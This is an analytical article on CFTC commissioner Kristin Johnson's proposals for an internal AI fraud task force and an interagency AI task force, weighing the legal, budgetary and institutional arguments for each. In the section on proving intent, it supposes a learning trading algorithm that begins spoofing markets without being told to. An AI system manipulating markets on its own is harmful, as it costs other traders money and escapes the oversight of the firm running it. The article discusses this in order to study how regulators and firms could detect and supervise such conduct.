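# Kristin N. Johnson's proposals for an AI fraud task force and an interagency AI task force

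## What Johnson proposed, and when

Kristin N. Johnson is an American law professor who served from March 2022 to September 2025 as a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures, swaps and other derivatives. From early 2024 she pressed the agency to prepare for artificial intelligence in its markets, and her suggestions included two new bodies. One was an AI fraud task force inside the CFTC's enforcement division. The other was an interagency AI task force, in which eight federal financial regulators would share information and align their guidance on AI. Johnson did not propose that the interagency task force pursue fraud, though news reports confused the two.

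### The agency and the commissioner

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat or oil. Farmers, energy companies and banks use derivatives to protect themselves against price swings, and speculators trade them for profit. Congress created the CFTC in 1974 to oversee futures trading, and gave it authority over most swaps after the 2008 financial crisis. The agency is small. When Johnson gave her farewell speech at the Brookings Institution, her host said that the CFTC "has not been at the forefront" of financial regulation and that digital assets had thrust it there (Brookings, *Future Of Financial Services Regulation*, transcript, 2025).

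The CFTC's Division of Enforcement investigates suspected fraud and market manipulation and brings civil cases under the Commodity Exchange Act. It can seek a fine (a civil monetary penalty), the return of money to victims and a ban on trading, but not a prison sentence. The Justice Department handles criminal prosecution, and in large cases the two work in parallel. Johnson's *Futureproofing Financial Markets* (2024) describes one such case, in which Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, used an algorithm to flood the Chicago Mercantile Exchange with sell orders he did not mean to fill. Both agencies investigated him. The CFTC's case ended in a consent order, a civil settlement that a court approves, and the Justice Department prosecuted him separately. A fraud team inside the CFTC would have worked on civil cases.

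The Commission has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. They vote on rules and enforcement cases, and the chairman directs the staff. A single commissioner can therefore argue publicly for a task force but cannot set one up. In February 2025, by contrast, Caroline Pham, then acting chairman, announced that the enforcement division's nine task forces would become two, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*. The CFTC (2025) called one of the new teams the Complex Fraud Task Force and the other the Retail Fraud and General Enforcement Task Force. The division evidently used such task forces routinely to organise its staff, and the agency's leadership could rearrange them by announcement. Johnson's request for an interagency task force was harder to meet, because even a willing CFTC could only invite the other seven regulators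 to join.

Johnson had addressed AI in finance before she joined the CFTC. *Statement Of CFTC Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson On Her Departure* (2025) lists her earlier positions: an analyst's post at Goldman Sachs before law school, a clerkship with a federal judge, practice at Simpson Thacher & Bartlett in New York and London, an in-house post at J.P. Morgan Chase, then professorships at Tulane and Emory. In July 2019 she testified on AI in financial technology before the House Financial Services Committee's Artificial Intelligence Task Force (a congressional panel unrelated to her later proposals), and in April 2021 she appeared before one of the committee's subcommittees. The Senate confirmed her unanimously on 28 March 2022.

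Johnson could do some things without a vote. She sponsored the Market Risk Advisory Committee, a panel of exchanges, clearinghouses, brokers, academics and public interest advocates that makes non-binding recommendations to the CFTC. Early in 2024 she set up a Future of Finance Subcommittee under it, which took on designing a survey of how firms and people registered with the CFTC use AI. She also worked with CFTC staff on the agency's first request for public comment on AI, issued on 25 January 2024. The survey and the request were meant to gather information, and neither needed new enforcement staff or another agency's consent.

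### AI-enabled fraud and AI washing

The phrase "AI fraud" covers two kinds of misconduct. In one, AI-enabled fraud, someone uses AI to deceive the victim. Johnson's *Building A Regulatory Framework for AI in Financial Markets* (2024) gives the example of a branch manager of a Japanese company in Hong Kong who received a call that used a clone of the parent company director's voice. The caller told him to transfer $35 million for a pending acquisition. The manager recognized the voice, had emails confirming the deal, and sent the money.

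AI washing is a false or exaggerated claim that a product or trading scheme uses AI. In a July 2025 speech, *Artificial Intelligence In Financial Markets*, Johnson said it is often ordinary fraud under an AI label. Her main example is a South African company that told investors a proprietary AI bot was trading their Bitcoin at high returns. The bot did not exist. The company traded little, mostly at a loss, and misappropriated the funds. The CFTC obtained a $1.7 billion penalty, which Johnson called the agency's largest ever.

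The difference matters because Johnson called for heavier penalties on people who "intentionally use AI technologies" to commit fraud. That wording clearly covers a swindler who uses a cloned voice, but one who lies about having a bot has used no AI. Johnson did not consistently separate the two kinds of fraud. In Johnson's *Future-Proofing Financial Markets* (2024), the footnote to a sentence about bad actors developing "more sophisticated threats using AI" cites a foreign-exchange scheme whose operators allegedly misrepresented their use of AI, and a CFTC warning about fraudsters who exploit public interest in AI trading. Both are closer to AI washing. She never said which kind her fraud team would mainly pursue, though each would require different enforcement skills.

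### From February 2024 to September 2025

Johnson first set out her programme at the New York City Bar Association on 23 February 2024. She asked the CFTC to consider a survey of firms' use of AI, heavier civil penalties for those who abuse it, and an interagency task force to harmonise AI regulation across financial markets. She named the task force's eight members that day. She did not yet propose a fraud task force, and instead sought to deter fraud through penalties that the CFTC would impose in its own cases.

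Johnson again kept the two subjects separate on 25 April, at a legal and compliance conference of the Futures Industry Association, a trade body. She asked the CFTC to "lead in creating" the interagency body, through which eight agencies would share information and work on AI guidelines. Under a separate heading, she discussed fraud and manipulation, which she treated as a matter for the CFTC under its Commodity Exchange Act powers, and the difficulty of proving intent when an algorithm does the trading. The separation between the two subjects therefore predates the fraud task force.

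Johnson proposed the fraud task force on 2 May, the day after the CFTC announced its first chief AI officer. Her statement to the agency's Technology Advisory Committee, *Articulating an Agenda for Regulating AI* (2024), reviewed three proposals she had made that spring: a framework of principles, heavier penalties and the interagency body. It also previewed two more from a speech she was to give the next day. She suggested a series of public roundtables and an "AI Fraud Enforcement Task Force", which the CFTC itself should create to guard against misuse of AI in its markets.

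That next speech was at a fintech symposium in New York, which the CFTC's *Commissioner Johnson to Give Remarks and Participate in Fireside Chat* (2024) lists as a joint event of Rutgers Law School and the law firm Sidley Austin. The CFTC did not include the speech in its running list of her statements, and the best account is a news report, The Block's *CFTC Commissioner Johnson proposes AI recommendations, looping in DeFi* (2024). According to the report, Johnson proposed a fraud task force of attorneys and investigators from various offices within the enforcement division, and a separate interagency task force that would include regulators such as the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

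On 5 December 2024, CFTC staff issued an advisory reminding firms that their existing legal duties apply whatever technology they use. Johnson supported the advisory and proposed four further measures: an AI fraud task force, better information on firms' use of AI, an interagency task force "among market and prudential regulators", and a formal policy of heavier penalties. (Market regulators police trading and conduct; prudential regulators supervise the soundness of banks and similar institutions.) She could not order the creation of the fraud task force herself, and wrote that she "would welcome an opportunity to work with our Division of Enforcement" on it.

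On 20 January 2025, the day of the presidential inauguration, Johnson spoke at Davos. *Collaboration for the Intelligent Age* (2025) lists the interagency task force under dialogue and learning. Under supervisory resources, Johnson asked the enforcement division to set up an "AI Task Force", whose name omitted "fraud" although the team was still to have expertise in AI-based fraud. Someone who heard only the two names could easily have taken them for one body. Four days later, at the University of Chicago Law School, she used the fraud task force's fuller name in the heading "An AI Fraud Task Force to Tackle Fraud Full Force". In that speech, *Charting the Future of Financial Regulation* (2025), she argued for "interagency coordination" and harmonised rules but did not propose an interagency task force to carry them out.

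Johnson came closest to linking fraud with interagency coordination on 7 April 2025, at an AI summit for the investment industry. Her *Using AI To Combat Cybersecurity and Fraud Risks* (2025) is about fraud and lists the interagency task force as one of the next steps. She suggested that collaboration might help smaller financial institutions, which lack the data that large ones have to train their own fraud-detection models. This example concerns fraud prevention by private firms. The interagency body's job was still to develop "guidelines, tools, benchmarks, and best practices", and she gave it no investigators or cases. She did not mention the enforcement team.

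The clearest evidence that Johnson thought of the two task forces as separate is that she listed them under different headings when she reviewed her AI work on 21 May 2025, the day she announced that she would leave. "An Inter-Agency Task Force – Collaboration and Coordination" covered roundtables and open dialogue among regulators, firms and the public. "CFTC AI Fraud and Market Manipulation Task Force" covered an "internal" team within the Division of Enforcement and the heavier penalties. By then she had grouped the penalties with the fraud team, which makes sense, since both belong to enforcement.

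After that, Johnson no longer mentioned the fraud task force in her speeches on AI. In *Exploring AI Risks And Opportunities Across The Digital And Cyber Landscape* (2025), delivered at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas on 29 May, she asked for a coordinated effort against cyber threats but named neither task force. She also named neither in *The Future Of Finance* (2025), delivered in London on 18 June, where she called collaboration the most fundamental of her AI policies. On 8 July she spoke at a George Washington University conference on whether AI can reduce compliance burdens. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *A CFTC Commissioner's and Legal Scholar's Perspectives on AI and Regulatory Accountability* (2025), she renewed her call there for the interagency task force and for heavier penalties. The absence of the fraud task force is more noticeable in this speech than in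 the others because she spent a good part of it on AI washing and enforcement.

The *Farewell Address Of CFTC Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson*, given at Brookings on 3 September, dealt mostly with crypto failures and prediction markets. On AI, Johnson warned of fraud and asked financial regulators to coordinate, harmonise their expectations and share more information, but she did not name either task force.

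| Date | Occasion | AI fraud task force | Interagency AI task force | Heavier penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Feb 2024 | New York City Bar Association | No | Yes | Yes |
| 25 Apr 2024 | Futures Industry Association | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 May 2024 | CFTC Technology Advisory Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 May 2024 | Rutgers and Sidley Austin symposium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 Dec 2024 | Statement on the staff advisory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
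| 20 Jan 2025 | Davos | Yes, as "AI Task Force" | Yes | No |
| 24 Jan 2025 | University of Chicago | Yes | Coordination only | In passing |
| 7 Apr 2025 | GAIM Ops AI Summit | No | Yes | No |
| 21 May 2025 | Departure statement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 29 May 2025 | Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas | No | Coordination only | No |
| 18 Jun 2025 | RegHub Summit, London | No | Coordination only | No |
| 8 Jul 2025 | George Washington University | No | Yes | Yes |
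| 3 Sep 2025 | Brookings Institution | No | Coordination only | No |

Johnson named the interagency task force on nine of these thirteen occasions and the fraud task force on six. She proposed the interagency task force about ten weeks earlier and still included it among her proposals seven weeks after she last named the fraud task force. The fraud task force nevertheless received more press coverage.

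### How the press merged them

Johnson's statement of 2 May 2024 was easy to misread. It mentions three task forces, including a group of senior CFTC officials who had worked on the request for comment, and one summary of the interagency proposal omits the word "force", so that she appears to call for "an interagency task". The crypto news site Cointelegraph's *CFTC commissioner wants to create AI fraud task force* takes its headline from the newest proposal. RegTech Africa's *CFTC Commissioner Proposes AI Fraud Task Force* has a similar headline but opens with her three older proposals. The only task force among those is the interagency one, meant to "evaluate and harmonize" guidance, so a reader would conclude that this was the fraud task force. The headline most likely came from the preview in her statement, and the text from the summary above it.

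The same thing happened in December, when Khasawneh's *CFTC commissioner calls for artificial intelligence fraud task force* (2024), an article in the derivatives trade publication FOW, opened with the news that US regulators "need to work together" to establish an AI task force. The headline fits the team inside the CFTC, but the opening sentence fits the body of eight regulators. Johnson had asked for both the day before, as separate items in one sentence.

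Johnson left the heavier penalties out of her April 2025 speech but listed them again about six weeks later. Global Relay's *CFTC's Johnson highlights cyber collaboration amid NIST, CISA cuts* suggested that the omission might signal a change in the agency's priorities. That reads too much into it, both because she listed the penalties again and because she had said in the speech that her views were her own and not the Commission's.

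## The AI fraud task force inside the CFTC

Johnson described the fraud task force in a few sentences spread over several speeches, and never published a plan for it. The Block had reported that the team would include a mix of attorneys and investigators. At Davos in January 2025, Johnson added that its leaders should combine the division's traditional skills with "a depth of experience and expertise in AI-based fraud". She also asked for more resources to train supervisory staff and improve surveillance, so that the agency could catch schemes that use AI to pick out victims or steal from them. By May 2025 she had added market manipulation to the team's name, which suggests that it would have dealt with trading algorithms as well as scams.

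Johnson gave no headcount or budget for the task force. She also did not say whether members would leave their existing cases to join, how the team would choose its cases, or when it would refer a case to criminal prosecutors. The missing budget was a weakness. In her Chicago speech, Johnson said that the CFTC had taken on more digital-asset work in recent years "without any increase in budget". Unless Congress provided more money, the new team would have had to take its people from other enforcement work.

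The closest model is the CFTC's Digital Assets Task Force. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of Finance*, a lecture at George Washington University, Johnson (2023) said its members gave specialist advice to the investigators and trial lawyers on each case and coordinated efforts across the division's offices. The CFTC had by then brought 133 cases involving digital assets, including 47 in fiscal year 2023, of which 44 concerned fraud or manipulation. An AI team built the same way would have advised on more cases than it ran. But the crypto specialists had a steady supply of cases that were clearly theirs, and Johnson gave no comparable count for AI.

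### The team the CFTC already had

The CFTC also had a unit whose remit included AI. On 29 June 2023, ten months before Johnson proposed her task force, the CFTC (2023) announced a Cybersecurity and Emerging Technologies Task Force of attorneys and investigators from different enforcement offices, almost exactly the staffing she later suggested. Its members were to prosecute cases, advise colleagues and coordinate with the agency's other divisions. They would check registrants' cybersecurity controls and prosecute both hacks aimed at manipulating commodity markets and thefts of inside information that relied on technology. They would also explore what role AI might play in violations of the law and make sure that registrants properly supervised their use of it.

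Johnson did not say what a second team would have added, and she did not mention the 2023 task force when she called for hers in May and December 2024 or in January and May 2025. The best answer comes from the wording of the 2023 task force's remit. The task force was to prosecute hacking and data theft, but its job on AI was to explore. Its list of duties also left out ordinary investor fraud, such as a deepfake video that advertises a commodity pool (a fund that trades futures or currencies with investors' pooled money). A dedicated team would have had a clearer job, and staff who did not also have to pursue hackers. Still, the CFTC could have achieved much of this by rewriting the existing remit and hiring a few specialists.

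Johnson's task force might also have overlapped with existing ones. *CFTC To Reorganize Task Forces and End 'Regulation by Enforcement'* (Meister, Silverman and colleagues, 2025) lists the division's nine task forces at the start of 2025, including separate teams for spoofing, digital assets and romance scams. A fraudster who courted victims with a cloned voice and took their money in Bitcoin could have fallen under three of the nine, and Johnson's team would have been a fourth. She did not explain how the division would share such a case. Her proposal arguably became stronger after February 2025, when the agency merged all nine into two, because no team dedicated to technology remained.

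### Heavier penalties

On 2 May 2024, Johnson gave the legal basis for her companion proposal of heavier penalties for intentional misuse of AI. She explained that the Commodity Exchange Act requires penalties to relate to the gravity of the offence, and that gravity is the primary consideration in setting them under the CFTC's enforcement manual. The manual's factors include the consequences of the violation and its effect on market integrity and customer protection. An offence is graver if AI increases its "scope, sophistication, or potential damage", and a heavier penalty "may be appropriate".

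On this reasoning, using AI is not an aggravating factor in itself. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to polish one email to one victim has done nothing worse than a fraudster who writes well. Using AI to run thousands of tailored conversations at once is probably a graver offence, but the CFTC could already take the number of victims into account. A special policy would therefore add little to the agency's powers and would serve mainly as a warning. Johnson did say that bad actors "must be put on notice". A fixed extra penalty for any use of AI would go further, but it would fit the gravity test badly.

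Johnson was inconsistent about the form the change should take. In February 2024 she encouraged "the adoption of regulation" imposing heavier penalties, and in December she asked for a formal policy. A policy could guide what enforcement staff seek in settlements and in court without a new rule.

Johnson had two precedents for heavier penalties. Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, had announced that the Justice Department would seek stiffer sentences where the misuse of AI made an offence significantly more dangerous. In October 2023 the CFTC's enforcement division had advised that penalties must be high enough that companies do not treat them as a cost of doing business. Neither precedent is evidence that heavier penalties would reduce AI fraud. In December 2024 Johnson wrote that they "will stymie the proliferation of misconduct", then in the next paragraph made the more defensible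 claim that they "may serve as a deterrent".

### Cheaper fraud, and a theft outside the CFTC's reach

Johnson's argument for both measures, pieced together from her speeches, is roughly as follows. AI makes fraud cheaper to commit and harder to detect. It also makes intent harder to prove, which matters because the CFTC must prove a culpable state of mind in many fraud and manipulation cases. Specialist staff would help the agency find and prove such cases, and heavier penalties would discourage people from trying. Finally, people who disagree about the merits of AI should still be able to agree on stopping fraudsters from using it.

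Johnson based her claim about cost mainly on a March 2024 Treasury Department report on AI and cybersecurity in finance. The Treasury had noted that synthetic identity fraud, in which criminals combine real and invented personal details, was growing faster. It expected such fraud to increase as generative AI reduced the money, skill and time required. In April 2025 Johnson drew on the same report to warn that fraudsters can imitate the voices and faces that financial firms use to verify customers. She added that fraudsters posing as chief executives had persuaded employees to make unauthorised transfers, causing millions in losses. At the Dallas Fed the next month, she quoted a finding of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of senior US regulators, that AI tools may make cyberattacks "much easier for a less sophisticated adversary".

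This evidence is good reason to think that AI helps fraudsters, but most of it concerns banks, payments and attacks on computer networks. Johnson offered no estimate of how much AI-enabled fraud there was in the markets the CFTC oversees, and without one it is hard to judge whether the agency needed a whole team.

Her most vivid example, the $35 million voice-cloning theft, has the same weakness. She first told the story in her 2023 lecture, citing a *Forbes* article by Thomas Brewster, and repeated it when she first proposed heavier penalties. The CFTC's broadest anti-fraud provision, section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act, prohibits deception in connection with a swap, a sale of a commodity in interstate commerce, or a futures contract on a registered exchange. The manager in Hong Kong made a bank transfer for what he believed was a corporate acquisition. In Johnson's account, nobody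 traded a swap, a future or a commodity. The theft was a case for the police, and the CFTC would almost certainly have had no jurisdiction even if the victim had been a US company.

A fraudster using the same technique could easily fall under the CFTC's jurisdiction. Someone might clone a broker's voice to talk a customer into a fraudulent currency-trading scheme, or fake a recording of an oil minister announcing a production cut to move the price of crude futures. Johnson came closer to the agency's work in December 2024, when she spoke of "deepfake investment schemes" that lure vulnerable investors. Had the CFTC set up the task force, it would have had to determine which market a new case involved before considering whether the fraudster used AI.

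### A trading bot that did not exist

The CFTC clearly had jurisdiction over Mirror Trading International, a South African company whose supposed trading bot did not exist. According to *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Regarding CFTC Consent Order* (Johnson, 2023), the company and its chief executive, Cornelius Johannes Steynberg, took in nearly 30,000 bitcoin from at least 23,000 people in the United States, supposedly for a commodity pool that traded foreign currency.

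In April 2023 a federal court in Texas ordered Steynberg to pay $1,733,838,372 in restitution to victims and a civil monetary penalty of the same amount, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders South African CEO to Pay Over $3.4 Billion* (2023). The penalty was the highest in any CFTC case. The headline of The Block's *Bitcoin scam sees US court impose record $3.4 billion fine* calls the combined total a fine, although half of it was restitution. In July 2025 Johnson said that the CFTC had obtained the record penalty against the company, but according to the CFTC it was part of the judgment against Steynberg. The company settled in September 2023 and agreed to pay the same $1.73 billion in restitution, presumably for the same losses.

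AI was only a sales claim in this scheme. To prove the fraud, the CFTC had to show what the company told investors and what it did with their bitcoin. Marketing material and account records can establish both, and a lawyer can read them without understanding machine learning. An AI specialist might have doubted the advertised returns sooner, but so might anyone who understood currency trading.

The case therefore supports an obvious objection to Johnson's proposals, that existing law already works. Johnson herself said in July 2025 that the case showed the CFTC could tackle AI-related misconduct "using existing legal tools". The Commodity Exchange Act's provisions on fraud, manipulation and spoofing apply whatever technology the wrongdoer uses.

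This objection to the task force is weaker than it looks. In December 2024 Johnson had listed the team under supervision and enforcement resources, and she was not asking for a new offence. An agency can have all the legal authority it needs and still lack people who can examine a trading model or explain one to a judge. The objection is stronger against the proposed penalties, because the gravity test already lets the CFTC seek larger ones in a serious case.

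Mirror Trading is also weaker evidence of the CFTC's strength than Johnson suggested. Steynberg did not contest the case (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, *Order for Final Judgment by Default*, 2023) and the company settled, so the CFTC never had to prove its allegations at trial.

The outcome is also weak evidence that penalties deter fraud. Steynberg was a fugitive from South African law enforcement when the court ordered him to pay. The company was in bankruptcy proceedings, and the settlement, quoted in BehindMLM's *CFTC secures $1.7 billion Mirror Trading International judgment*, barred the CFTC from collecting the restitution while a US bankruptcy court's stay lasted. It is hard to see what a larger penalty would have achieved against either of them. Heavier penalties are more likely to influence a registered firm with assets and a licence to lose. That may be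 a good reason to have them, but the "fraudsters conjuring up deepfake investment schemes" whom Johnson described in December 2024 seem unlikely to be registered firms.

### Proving intent when an algorithm trades

Johnson's argument about intent was stronger. In her April 2024 speech, she explained how the standard had changed for *scienter*, the culpable state of mind that a fraud case requires. Before 2010, the CFTC had to prove four things to win a manipulation case: that the defendant could influence prices, that an artificial price existed, that the defendant caused it, and that the defendant specifically intended to cause it. The Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's response to the financial crisis, added a broader ban on manipulative and deceptive devices. The CFTC implemented the ban through Regulation 180.1, modelled on the SEC's main anti-fraud rule for securities.

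Under Regulation 180.1, the CFTC can win by showing that the defendant acted "intentionally or recklessly". The CFTC defines recklessness as conduct that "departs so far from the standards of ordinary care" that it is hard to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. Courts accept both direct evidence of intent, such as an incriminating message, and circumstantial evidence from which a judge or jury can infer it.

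The Sarao case had direct evidence. Sarao placed orders he meant to cancel, which is called spoofing. Other traders took his sell orders for E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts on the main US share index, as a sign the price would fall. He then bought at the lower price and cancelled the orders. According to Johnson's 2023 lecture, Sarao made $50 million in profits before and after the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share indices fell 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered.

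The authorities took years to find Sarao. They first focused on an automated program that had sold 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for a single investment firm, and his part came to light only in 2015. His messages, once they had them, made his intent plain. He had asked a programmer to make the software "workable in terms of me moving the market like we discussed", and had written that when he was short, and so stood to gain from a fall, he wanted to "spoof [the market] down". The court cited these messages as evidence that he meant to place orders he would not execute. He admitted spoofing and manipulation in the CFTC's case, and pleaded guilty in the criminal case to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing.

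Sarao's software did what he had asked for, so the CFTC could point to a human plan. In February 2024 Johnson raised the harder possibility that a trading program could learn from experience that spoofing is associated with higher returns, and begin to spoof without anyone having suggested it. In that case there would be no message to a programmer. In April she cited a paper by Michael Barr, Michael Wellman and their co-authors, which attributes the difficulty to such an algorithm's "lack of any mental state attributable directly to a designer".

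How Regulation 180.1 would apply depends on what people at the firm knew. If the compliance staff saw alerts that the program kept placing and cancelling large orders, and the firm left it running because it made money, the CFTC would have a reasonable argument for recklessness. If the firm had tested and monitored the program but missed the pattern, the agency would struggle to make that argument, and quite possibly nobody would have broken the rule, even though other traders had lost money to a manipulated price.

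A specialist team would have been most useful here. Investigators who understood machine learning would know to ask for the objective the developers gave the program, their test results, the records of each version and the alerts the program set off. They could also judge whether a competent developer would have foreseen the spoofing. All of this is circumstantial evidence of what the firm knew, and a lawyer used to reading traders' emails might not think to request it. However, the team could not have changed the legal standard, and Johnson did not propose to change it.

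Heavier penalties would not help with a program that learns to manipulate by itself, because Johnson reserved them for intentional misuse and the CFTC cannot show intent in such a case. A more promising approach is to ask whether the firm supervised its software properly, which does not depend on anyone's intent. The 2023 task force already had this in its remit, and Johnson's draft principles for AI regulation covered it. She wanted firms to be able to say what would stop a learning program from spoofing, and whether their managers understood the technology well enough to oversee it. But this approach applies only to firms that have a duty to supervise, so it would not cover an unregistered trader with a home-made program.

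### Common ground and few replies

In January 2025 Johnson said that preventing AI fraud "should be common ground", whatever people thought of AI in general. In April she said the CFTC and the industry shared the aim of preventing fraud, and cited letters from trade bodies and exchanges responding to the agency's 2024 request for comment. The World Federation of Exchanges had written that AI could help reduce market manipulation. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, had said its members were evaluating or piloting AI tools to prevent fraud.

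These letters date from April 2024, before Johnson had proposed the fraud task force, and the passages she cited are about firms' own use of AI. They show that the industry wants to catch fraudsters, but not that it wanted a new enforcement team or heavier penalties. In one of the letters, the Futures Industry Association and the exchange operators CME and ICE asked the CFTC to concentrate on particular uses of AI, "not the technology as a whole". They were writing about regulation in general, but a critic could make the same argument against an enforcement team defined by a technology.

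Few people responded to her directly. Her fellow commissioners appear not to have answered in public. In the trade publication *Compliance Week*, Nicodemus (2024) reported her call for heavier penalties without quoting any reaction. Lawyers mostly passed the news on. Orrick's *CFTC Commissioner discusses AI in financial services* (2025) mentions the penalties and FindKnowDo's *CFTC Commissioner Calls for Collaboration, Highlights Known Risks of AI and Crypto* mentions the task force, both without comment. The silence is weak evidence of approval or opposition, because Johnson had offered no draft policy, budget or list of cases to respond to.

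## The task force of eight financial regulators

Johnson named the same eight members for the interagency AI task force in February 2024 and in July 2025. The table shows what each agency oversees. All entries except the FHFA's draw on *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Agency | What it oversees |
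|---|---|
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Futures, swaps and other derivatives markets |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities markets, including exchanges, brokers and investment funds |
| Federal Reserve | Companies that own banks, and state-chartered banks that join the Federal Reserve System |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | National banks and federal savings associations |
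| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Deposit insurance, and state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System |
| National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) | Federal credit unions, and insurance for savings in most credit unions |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Financial products sold to consumers, such as mortgages and credit cards |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) | The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the Federal Home Loan Banks |

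### What the eight agencies would do

In the same February speech, Johnson called for regulators to work together to survey how firms use AI across financial markets. They would then look for correlations that could endanger the whole system, which might arise if many firms relied on similar models and all sold at once. They would also agree on uniform standards for technical bodies and Congress to consult. No single agency could do this alone, since the CFTC, for example, can ask a futures broker about its trading software but has no authority to ask a credit union how it decides on loans.

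In her *Opening Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Before the Market Risk Advisory Committee* (15 March 2024), Johnson added that the task force should focus on sharing information and that the CFTC "should lead in creating" it. She did not say whether the CFTC would also chair it. In July 2025 she said the agency was "well positioned to lead" on AI because its rules set out principles and apply to any technology. She had also pointed out, in her Chicago speech, that by 2015 the CFTC had finished a larger share of its rules under the Dodd-Frank Act than other US financial regulators, with a smaller staff. These are reasons to trust the CFTC with the job, but they would not oblige the Federal Reserve to take part.

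Johnson's proposed task force could recommend and evaluate, but it would have no power over its members. Each agency would decide whether to change its own rules.

### The AI Safety Institute and the 2023 executive order

The task force's remaining work was to advise the AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration had announced the institute in late 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Johnson explained in February 2024 that the institute would turn NIST's existing framework for managing AI risk into practical tests and guidance. These would cover subjects such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and ways to mark AI-generated content. Regulators could then use the guidance when writing or enforcing rules. NIST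 had also just set up a consortium of hundreds of organisations to support the institute, and Johnson presented her task force as a contribution to the consortium's work.

Johnson modeled the task force's duties on the institute's. The White House had said that the institute would create "guidelines, tools, benchmarks, and best practices" for finding and reducing dangerous capabilities in AI systems. She wanted the regulators to help the institute produce the same four things for the use and regulation of AI in financial services, and to evaluate the institute's proposals.

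This division of labour was sensible, at least on paper, because NIST knew how to design a test and the regulators knew what could go wrong at a bank or an exchange. For instance, a benchmark for a customer-service chatbot might measure how often it misstates account fees, and a bank regulator would know which mistakes break the law. But the institute focused mainly on dangerous capabilities, and Johnson did not explain how much of its time finance would get. By July 2025, after the change of administration, she was describing a task force that would develop the guidelines itself.

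Johnson also relied on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order encouraged independent regulators to consider using their full authority against fraud, discrimination, threats to privacy and risks to financial stability. It also suggested that they clarify how existing rules apply to AI, including a firm's duty to check AI services it buys from other companies. In May 2024 Johnson accurately called her task force "consistent with" the administration's expectations, though the passages she quoted encouraged each regulator to act and did not ask them to form a joint body.

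### One firm, several regulators

Johnson's main argument, set out most fully in her May 2024 statement, was that the firms the CFTC oversees often answer to other regulators too. A firm may run several businesses, register with two agencies or belong to a large banking group. AI could cause problems in any part of such a firm, and agencies working separately might write conflicting rules.

A banking group might own a national bank, a securities broker and a swap dealer. The OCC would supervise the bank, the SEC the broker, the CFTC the swap dealer and the Federal Reserve the parent company. If all three businesses bought the same language model from the same supplier, their three regulators could examine it and each ask for different tests. An agency that found a fault might have no routine way to warn the others.

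The risk is real, but Johnson offered little evidence that AI rules already conflicted. In Chicago she cited a December 2024 Treasury Department report in which firms complained of "different regulatory standards among financial firms for the same activities". That complaint is mostly about fairness between competitors, such as a bank and a nonbank lender, and does not show that any firm had to break one agency's AI rule to obey another's. The industry representatives who spoke to GAO generally thought regulators' existing powers were sufficient. Several wanted clearer guidance, for example on how well a firm must be able to explain a model's decisions, and some said that uncertainty made firms cautious about using AI. Either joint guidance or clear guidance from each agency separately would help with that.

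Regulators had not yet written many AI rules to harmonise. GAO found that they mostly applied existing law whether or not a firm used AI, with a few documents specific to the technology, such as the CFTC's December 2024 advisory. The task force may therefore have been premature, or well timed, since agencies can agree more easily before each has a rulebook to defend. Johnson had some support for the second view, because she had compared guidance from US and international bodies in her March 2024 statement and found that they broadly agreed on governance, explainability, data quality, bias and testing.

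The agencies also have different legal duties, which limits how far they can harmonise their rules. The CFPB, for instance, has issued two circulars on what lenders must tell people when they deny them credit based on a complex model, and futures trading has no equivalent. Johnson acknowledged in Chicago that each regulator has its own mission and mandate, then said that regulators "must work together to harmonize regulation" without defending that position. Her earlier call, in April 2024, for "parallel, harmonized safeguards" was a better answer, because parallel rules need not be identical. Eight agencies could agree on how a firm should test a model or vet a supplier, and leave the rules on credit denials to the CFPB.

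### The council that already existed

Johnson cited two precedents from the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis. One was a series of joint CFTC-SEC roundtables on swaps, held while regulators decided which swaps should go through a clearinghouse, a firm that stands between buyer and seller and covers the loss if either defaults. Traders, academics, public interest advocates and other regulators took part. Johnson valued the roundtables because they let staff study in depth a market that neither agency had directly overseen.

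The comparison is fair because AI in finance was similarly unfamiliar. But she used it mainly to support her separate proposal for public roundtables on AI. The swaps talks also had an advantage that talks on AI would lack, since Congress had ordered both agencies to regulate swaps and they had rules to write at the end.

The most serious objection to Johnson's plan is that her other precedent, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), already brought together all the regulators she wanted on the task force. Congress created the council in 2010 to watch for threats to the financial system. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the heads of all eight agencies on Johnson's list are voting members.

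GAO reported that by May 2025 FSOC had also set up an AI working group in which its members shared information, one of the main jobs Johnson intended for her task force. The Federal Reserve, OCC, FDIC and NCUA were also studying AI together, and the CFPB had met with other federal supervisors on subjects such as generative AI. The Treasury had started a partnership with industry that brought together FSOC's member agencies. In June 2024 it also asked the public about the risks and benefits of AI for firms, consumers and regulators, a request that formed the basis of its report *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*.

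Johnson knew about much of this and treated it as support for her proposal. In May 2024 she cited the Treasury partnership as a sign that others were "already engaging in this important work". In Chicago she quoted FSOC's own call for "further inter-agency discussions" on AI. She did not explain in either remark why the same agencies needed a second interagency group.

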